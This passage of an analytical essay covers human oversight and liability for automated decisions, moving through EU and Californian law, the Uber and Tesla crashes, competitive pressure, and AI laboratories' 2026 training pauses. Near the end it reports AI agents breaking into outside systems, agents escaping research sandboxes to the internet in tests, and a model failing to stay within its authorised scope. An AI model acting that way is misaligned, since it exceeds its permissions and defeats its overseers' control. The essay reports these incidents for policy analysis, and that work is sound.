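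In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by adding a person who merely signs off on the automated result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, since the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing.

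The ruling draws attention to what the person who signs a decision contributes, but it does not settle how much reliance on a score counts as strong. Following 95% of scores does not by itself show whether a loan officer is carefully checking a good system or not checking at all. In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used her data.

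Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a human overseer. Developers must build these systems so that the overseer can, among other things, stay aware of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on their output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

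The clause on over-reliance requires only that reviewers be aware of automation bias, not that they catch errors. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias did not reduce the number of events they missed. A developer could satisfy the clause with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but less than a week before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the earlier of the new dates applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, education, migration and employment. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and gives medical devices and machinery as examples of products with the later date. Systems already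 on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

Article 14 would probably never apply to the refund agent, because refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Ranking job applicants is on the list, but if the retailer used a similar agent for that, it would have until December 2027 to find someone competent to oversee it.

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It does not prescribe oversight, but it makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect, however careful the manufacturer has been. The injured person still has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume one if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A developer that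 keeps updating its system is also liable for defects that arise from the updates or from the system's continued learning.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. It would help someone run over by a delivery robot, but not a customer whose $180 refund the agent wrongly refused. She would have to rely on contract law or, like Moffatt, on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

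California has concentrated on automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using even the most innocuous tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed the narrower SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for discipline or dismissal. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer who "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

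The statute does not define "primarily relies", which gives employers an incentive to claim that they merely considered the software's output. The statute also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output. If a worker's badge failed and the attendance system marked her absent, the system's records will contain the same error. A careful reviewer would talk to her supervisor, but the law treats this as one option among several.

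Lawmakers weakened the bill further as they revised it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which records the successive versions, shows that lawmakers removed a worker's right to sue for damages. They also removed the references to "deactivation", the usual word for cutting off a driver or courier who works through an app. An earlier version entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of data used against them, while the final one entitles employees to a description of it. Enforcement is up to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who can seek a civil penalty of $500 per violation along with other remedies.

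### The responsibility gap

A court can order a company to pay for an automated decision, but it may still be unclear whether anyone deserves blame for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines nobody does. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
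2. For an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manufacturer decides how it works, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility.
3. A learning machine develops its own rules from the data it encounters. Nobody wrote those rules, and often nobody can read them.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore fully predict or control what it does.
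5. So for some of the harm it causes, nobody is fairly responsible.

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system does harm and no person seems fairly to blame, because nobody could foresee or control what the system did. Matthias thought societies would have to either do without such machines or accept that their usual ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

Suppose the refund agent learns from old cases that complaints with spelling mistakes are more often fraudulent, and begins to refuse them. An honest customer who writes poor English loses $180. The developer never saw the retailer's old cases, nobody at the retailer told the agent to look at spelling, and the clerk sees only running totals. Each of them could truthfully say that they neither knew about the rule nor chose it.

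The third step describes today's systems less accurately than the ones Matthias had in mind. Developers usually train a language model and then leave it unchanged until the next version, so they can test the same model that customers will use. But they can't test it on every complaint a customer might write, and nobody wrote the rules the model learned in training.

Critics say the first step demands too much. A man who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground cannot know which child it will bite, but we blame him because he knew it might bite someone. Likewise, they argue, people who deploy an unpredictable system know it is unpredictable and accept the risk. The retailer could not have foreseen the rule about spelling, but it could easily have foreseen that the agent would treat some group of customers unfairly, and it could have compared refusal rates before relying on the agent.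 In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson similarly argued that whether a gap opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility as they develop a technology, and that nothing in the technology makes one inevitable.

This reply works well against careless deployers, but it is weaker when the deployer has been careful. If the retailer had tested the agent thoroughly, compared refusal rates and kept an appeals desk, and the agent still wronged one customer in a way nobody had thought of, it would be hard to say what the retailer did wrong. Matthias would call this a gap. One could also call it an accident, like those in surgery or with bridges, and deny that someone is to blame for every harm. I think "accident" is usually the better description, but it is less comforting when a system makes millions of decisions, because even a very low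 rate of blameless errors then harms many people.

Another reply is that victims can be compensated even if no one is at fault. In *Learning Robots and Human Responsibility* (2006), Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini answered Matthias by pointing to forms of liability that don't require anyone to have foreseen or controlled the harm. Many legal systems already hold owners of dangerous animals and manufacturers of defective products strictly liable. The reasoning is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the damage and can usually insure against it. This closes most of the gap in compensation. But under strict product liability the claimant must still show that the product was defective, and an AI system that makes rare mistakes may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

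Compensating victims does not settle who is to blame. John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who suffer a serious wrong often want to see a guilty person punished. If nobody is guilty, they may be left dissatisfied or find a scapegoat.

A third group of critics objects that Matthias looks for one person who had all the relevant knowledge and control, when several people may each have had part of it. The developer knew from testing that the agent was unreliable on badly written complaints. A manager at the retailer skipped a trial on real cases to save two weeks, and another closed the appeals desk. None of them could have predicted the customer's $180 loss, but each made it more likely and could have acted otherwise. Courts regularly divide responsibility in such cases, sometimes in exact percentages.

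A well-known weakness of shared responsibility is that each party can blame another. If the contract between developer and retailer doesn't specify who monitors refusal rates, each may assume the other does. The tracing condition for meaningful human control guards against this by requiring at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Sharing responsibility can therefore fill the gap only if the parties agree on who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong.

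### Moral crumple zones

Even when several people share responsibility for a failure, the blame may settle on the one closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

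Elish's historical cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but this meant only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Misled about where the water was going, they reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts put much of the blame on operator error.

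She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that automation had taken over nearly all the flying while responsibility remained with the pilots.

A law that requires a human overseer can create a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its errors. To comply with a rule like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an employer might train a refund clerk about automation bias, then give her 14 seconds per case. When she misses an error, the employer can use the training record to argue that she knew the danger. The Act also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support, which ought to prevent this, but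 only if regulators and courts interpret "support" to include time.

The concept can also become an excuse. An operator with little control may still misuse what she has, so someone has to examine what she could have done.

### A safety driver in Arizona and a carmaker in Florida

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

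Uber had made several decisions that left Vasquez as the last safeguard. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving and programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash.

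The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash for an undisclosed sum.

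Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the operators at Three Mile Island do. Her job was to watch the road, and police thought that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. But Uber could have expected that some driver, alone in a car that nearly always drove itself, would eventually look away. The people who removed the second crew member from the car and disabled its emergency braking faced no charges.

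A Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver was not paying attention. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo in April 2019 with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

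Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, not McGee, for a defective design and for failing to warn drivers. McGee admitted he had not been driving safely, but Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. As Stempel reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025), Bloom wrote that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also noted that drivers might have trouble finding the warnings in the manual, which they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

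Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a Tesla promotional video, later found to have been staged, which told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla presumably meant this as praise for the car, but it is also a frank description of a moral crumple zone.

In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla alone has to pay them.

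Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' argument that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee had a false impression of Autopilot's safety. The case was still open in November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

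The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own $42.6 million, the punitive damages would drop to about $128 million. A Washington Legal Foundation lawyer objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That is a reason for Tesla to pay only a third of the compensation, as the jury decided. Punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, so the foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant.

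Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whether particular people or companies had committed a crime, while the Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a loss. Uber settled, so no jury decided its share, and even the Florida jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver. These two cases therefore don't show that American law has moved from blaming drivers to blaming manufacturers.

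### When does liability restore control?

A company can owe damages even for a decision that none of its employees could have stopped. The payment comes too late to prevent that harm, but the prospect of paying can give people more control over later decisions if it persuades the company to add a cap, a hold or a reviewer with enough time to intervene. Air Canada's employee noted Moffatt's complaint so that the airline could update the chatbot, but companies need a stronger reason to make expensive repairs than to make an easy one like this.

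Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a day, worth $60 each on average. Over 250 working days, the retailer keeps $300,000 it owes its customers. A better check would cost $50,000 a year and catch all these errors.

| What the retailer does | What happens | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the check | It pays every valid claim | $350,000 |
| Leaves the agent as it is | 2% of the customers sue and win their money back | $6,000 |
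| Leaves the agent as it is | A class action recovers all the money | $300,000 |
| Leaves the agent as it is | A class action recovers all the money and a court adds a $200,000 penalty | $500,000 |

Individual claims hardly affect the retailer, because few people go to court over $60. Even if the retailer repaid every customer, it would still have saved the cost of the check, so only a penalty on top of repayment makes the check worthwhile. Legal costs and angry customers might change this, but only if the retailer expected them.

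The economic case for punitive damages rests on incentives, and both sides in the Tesla appeal make claims about them. The US Chamber of Commerce and others argue that the verdict could stifle innovative products, according to Kang (2026) in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the reply from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Both can be right, because a penalty that exceeds the likely harm may keep a useful product off the market, while a penalty well below it leaves the company with little reason to repair a dangerous product.

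California's $500 penalty looks too small by this measure. If a manager who costs $60 an hour needs four hours to corroborate a dismissal properly, the review costs $240. The penalty alone would make the review worthwhile only if an employer that skipped it had more than a 48% chance of having to pay. Other remedies may give employers more reason to do the review, but an employee who can't sue the employer herself has to persuade an official to take up her case.

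The threat also has to reach someone who can change the system. Vasquez could not have restored the second crew member or the emergency brake, so her conviction could at most persuade other safety drivers to put away their phones. A judgment against the company would have reached the people who decided to do without them. Compensation was a weaker threat to the government that ran Robodebt, because taxpayers paid it. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the rulings attracted little attention, and it kept averaging other people's income for more than two years. It stopped only when a Federal Court test case threatened the whole scheme.

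Courts are also slow. More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict. Regulators can act sooner and cover many more cars at once. In December 2023, after an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers.

Victims and regulators also need evidence, which the company often holds. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. Companies can also try to change the law. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

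Liability is a much weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed the defendant's assets, a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A developer worth $10 million can lose no more than $10 million, whether its system does $10 million or $10 billion in damage, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers inspected the system and charged more for a dangerous one, but they would struggle to price an event that has never happened.

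The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues that the law can deal with many mistakes by AI agents, but that harder questions arise once delegation turns into loss of control. If a system's owner can no longer stop it, a court judgment may compensate some of the victims but can't restore the owner's control. The threat of liability would therefore have to persuade the developer or deployer, before deployment, to limit the system's access or not release it.

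## Do speed and competition push people out of decisions?

Human review takes time and costs money. A firm that drops it can charge less or act sooner than a rival that keeps it, and the rival may then have to drop it too or lose customers. On this argument, firms can end up leaving decisions to machines even if they would all prefer to keep people involved, because each would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one to do so.

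Narayanan and Kapoor think such races are common and that regulation can end them, as it did in meatpacking and mining. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that "the race goes away" once companies have to pay for the harm they cause.

### Two retailers and a fine

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent has one rival of the same size, and each has to decide whether clerks will check its agent's riskier decisions. If both check, each earns $10 million a year. If only one stops checking, it saves on wages, cuts its prices and takes some of the other's customers, so it earns $13 million and the other earns $6 million. If both stop, both cut their prices but neither gains customers, and each earns $8 million.

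| Retailer | Rival | Profits with no fine (retailer, rival) | Profits with an expected fine of $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Checks | $10m, $10m | $10m, $10m |
| Skips | Checks | $13m, $6m | $9m, $6m |
| Checks | Skips | $6m, $13m | $6m, $9m |
| Skips | Skips | $8m, $8m | $4m, $4m |

With no fine, the retailer earns more by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does. It earns $13 million instead of $10 million if the rival checks, and $8 million instead of $6 million if the rival doesn't. The rival is in the same position, so both skip the checks and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include the losses of customers who are wrongly denied refunds.

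Suppose a regulator fines any firm that skips the checks $20 million and catches one offender in five each year. The expected fine is $4 million, which makes checking the better choice whatever the rival does. If the expected fine were less than $2 million, skipping would remain the better choice. At $2.5 million, a firm would earn more by skipping if its rival checks ($10.5 million versus $10 million), but more by checking if its rival skips ($6 million versus $5.5 million), so one firm would probably check and the other would not. Liability works the same way if enough customers sue.

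The table leaves out two ways to avoid the race. It assumes that each firm has only two choices, but a payment cap or a one-hour hold might cost much less than a clerk. It also assumes that customers care more about low prices than about mistakes. Stock trading is a good test of the first assumption, and self-driving cars are a test of the second.

### Trading at machine speed

Trading firms compete in fractions of a second, so a firm that asked a person to approve every order could not keep up. People have largely given up decisions about individual orders, but they still choose the strategies and set limits on what a program may buy, sell or lose.

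In 2012, the limits failed at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, and no colleague checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, an old function on the eighth server started sending out orders without tracking whether other traders had already filled them. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

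Staff had the authority to stop the server. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 emails about an error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. The account in which the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to a control that could block an order. At the average rate, the trades would have reached that limit in about a second.

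The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that required brokers to have automatic limits. The fine was much smaller than the trading loss, which Knight itself bore. Investors had to rescue the firm within days, and a rival took it over the following year. Knight did suffer competitively for its carelessness, but only after the limits had failed.

Regulators and exchanges have also added limits that apply to everyone. After the crash of May 2010, they introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, and they later tightened the ones for the whole market. Trading in US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Obeying a halt doesn't put a trader at a disadvantage, because competitors have to stop too.

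In trading, speed pushed people out of individual decisions, but people kept control through limits they set in advance. This works partly because an exchange can stop all its traders at once and a 15-minute halt does little damage.

### Did the safer car companies win?

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars to argue that careful companies can beat careless ones. They compared four companies and found that the safer ones had done better in the market. Alphabet's Waymo had expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. General Motors' Cruise had been more aggressive and was about to close. Uber had sold its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulators, and they left open how much its attitude to safety would hurt it.

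The comparison between Waymo and Cruise still seemed to support their argument in 2026. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and it raised $16 billion from investors. But two months earlier it had recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

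Tesla fits the argument less well. It started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without an employee in January 2026. Its service was much smaller than Waymo's, but investors valued the company at more than a trillion dollars. Neither the lawsuits nor the regulators had driven it out of the market.

Four companies are too few to show that safety caused success. Alphabet could afford to lose money on Waymo for more than a decade, and a poorer company with the same habits might have run out of cash. Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing on the role of the regulator, since California could take Cruise's cars off its roads by suspending a permit.

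The cars also show that a system can be safer with fewer people operating it. Waymo removed the driver, while most Tesla owners who use the company's driver-assistance software still have to supervise it. Waymo's staff can respond remotely when a car requests help, but they don't normally drive it. People still control where Waymo's cars operate, what software they use and whether they run at all.

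### More code than people can review

Software companies are going through this change now. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is added.

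The company reached the target only in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and AI wrote about 90% of them by the end. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
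| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People did more checking over this period, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on about 39. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and people commented on about 65 of them. Reviewers still fell behind, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

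He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly collapsed. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and developers may have given AI the safer tasks. The company had chosen a target that counted finished changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them, and that was enough to push reviewers out without pressure from a rival.

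Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true of code that people wrote alone.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes they made with AI. Amazon disputed how much AI had contributed to the outages. If the report is right, a company under heavy competitive pressure put people back into decisions once mistakes became expensive. But how much this approval helps depends on how much time senior engineers have to review the changes, and they presumably had other work to do.

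### How much judgement fits into a minute?

Armed forces compete under worse conditions than companies do, because no regulator can fine both sides and the side that decides more slowly may lose lives.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It must have passed realistic tests, and it must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions.

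Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when an enemy was already using faster weapons.

People can lose the time to think even when a weapon isn't autonomous. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI software to find and choose targets. About 20 people could do work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, and the corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to reject a picture of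 an empty field, but it is very little for working out whether there are civilians in a house.

The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024, citing intelligence officers, that some officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mostly checking that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that its analysts have to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they were formally in the loop, like the refund clerk, and had about as little time for each decision.

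### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who could limit the military's use of the model. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract and refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions by themselves. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and said private companies should not dictate how it conducts operations.

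In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defence contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also protected human responsibility for the use of force. But the wording OpenAI published bars its models from directing autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the Pentagon may still have a good deal of freedom.

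Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation. She remarked that if the Pentagon was worried, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). At the time, Claude was so embedded in military systems that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling still let the Pentagon choose another supplier.

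Anthropic lost the other case, over a designation under a different rule, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but that other parts of the government can still buy it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

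The dispute was about who controls a military AI system, the people who build it or the people who command it. Neither court decided whether the United States may use fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could keep its own model out of such weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from buying another, so a supplier's refusal protects the public much less than a law or treaty would.

### Can an AI laboratory stop?

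The companies that build the most powerful models face the retailer's dilemma too, since one that stops to repair its safeguards gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a pause unlikely when competition is closest.

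Yet between July and September, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Made public | Company | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Until 28 August |
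| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, and cybersecurity tests by outsiders | Several weeks for the training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next main model | At least six weeks |

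OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had planned to sell the model within weeks. In August, it said in a statement on its website that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

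So people can stop the training of the most advanced AI, even in a very competitive industry. The simple version of the competition argument is wrong that no laboratory would do this alone, although these laboratories were not quite alone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when every driver has to slow down, but noted that the laboratories had no formal agreement to do so. A pause puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when its main rival happens to be dealing with the same problem.

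The pauses were also short, and a lot of work continued during them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August. On the September pause, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found ways to reach the internet, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, and training resumed on 1 October.

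OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart, and the public heard about the restart three weeks after it happened, on 23 October. The day before, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

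### Promises to slow down

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. During the summer, AI company staff signed a letter asking the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, or "pacing the frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with almost that title. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

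On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A promise like this does not change the profits in the "no fine" column of the retailers' table. The outside auditor could still make a difference if its findings became public, because a company that broke its word might then lose customers or staff.

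The companies can't simply make a binding agreement among themselves to slow down, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking competition law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Competition law is meant to stop firms from avoiding competition at their customers' expense, and it has no obvious exception for cases where the customers also want the race to end.

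On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legislation instead. Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, *AI leaders beg* (2026), quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He wants compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. He also proposes that human researchers have about 60 to 90 days to study a much more capable new model before a company may use it to improve the next one.

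Anthropic is trying out its own waiting period of only 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei calls it a first step and expects that it may get longer. Anthropic would accept 60 to 90 days if everyone had to, and the difference is a rough indication of how much competition limits its caution.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as laboratories proved their safeguards at each level. Laboratories would need a common measure to apply it, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. In the UA.News account, OpenAI also did not say what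 should happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

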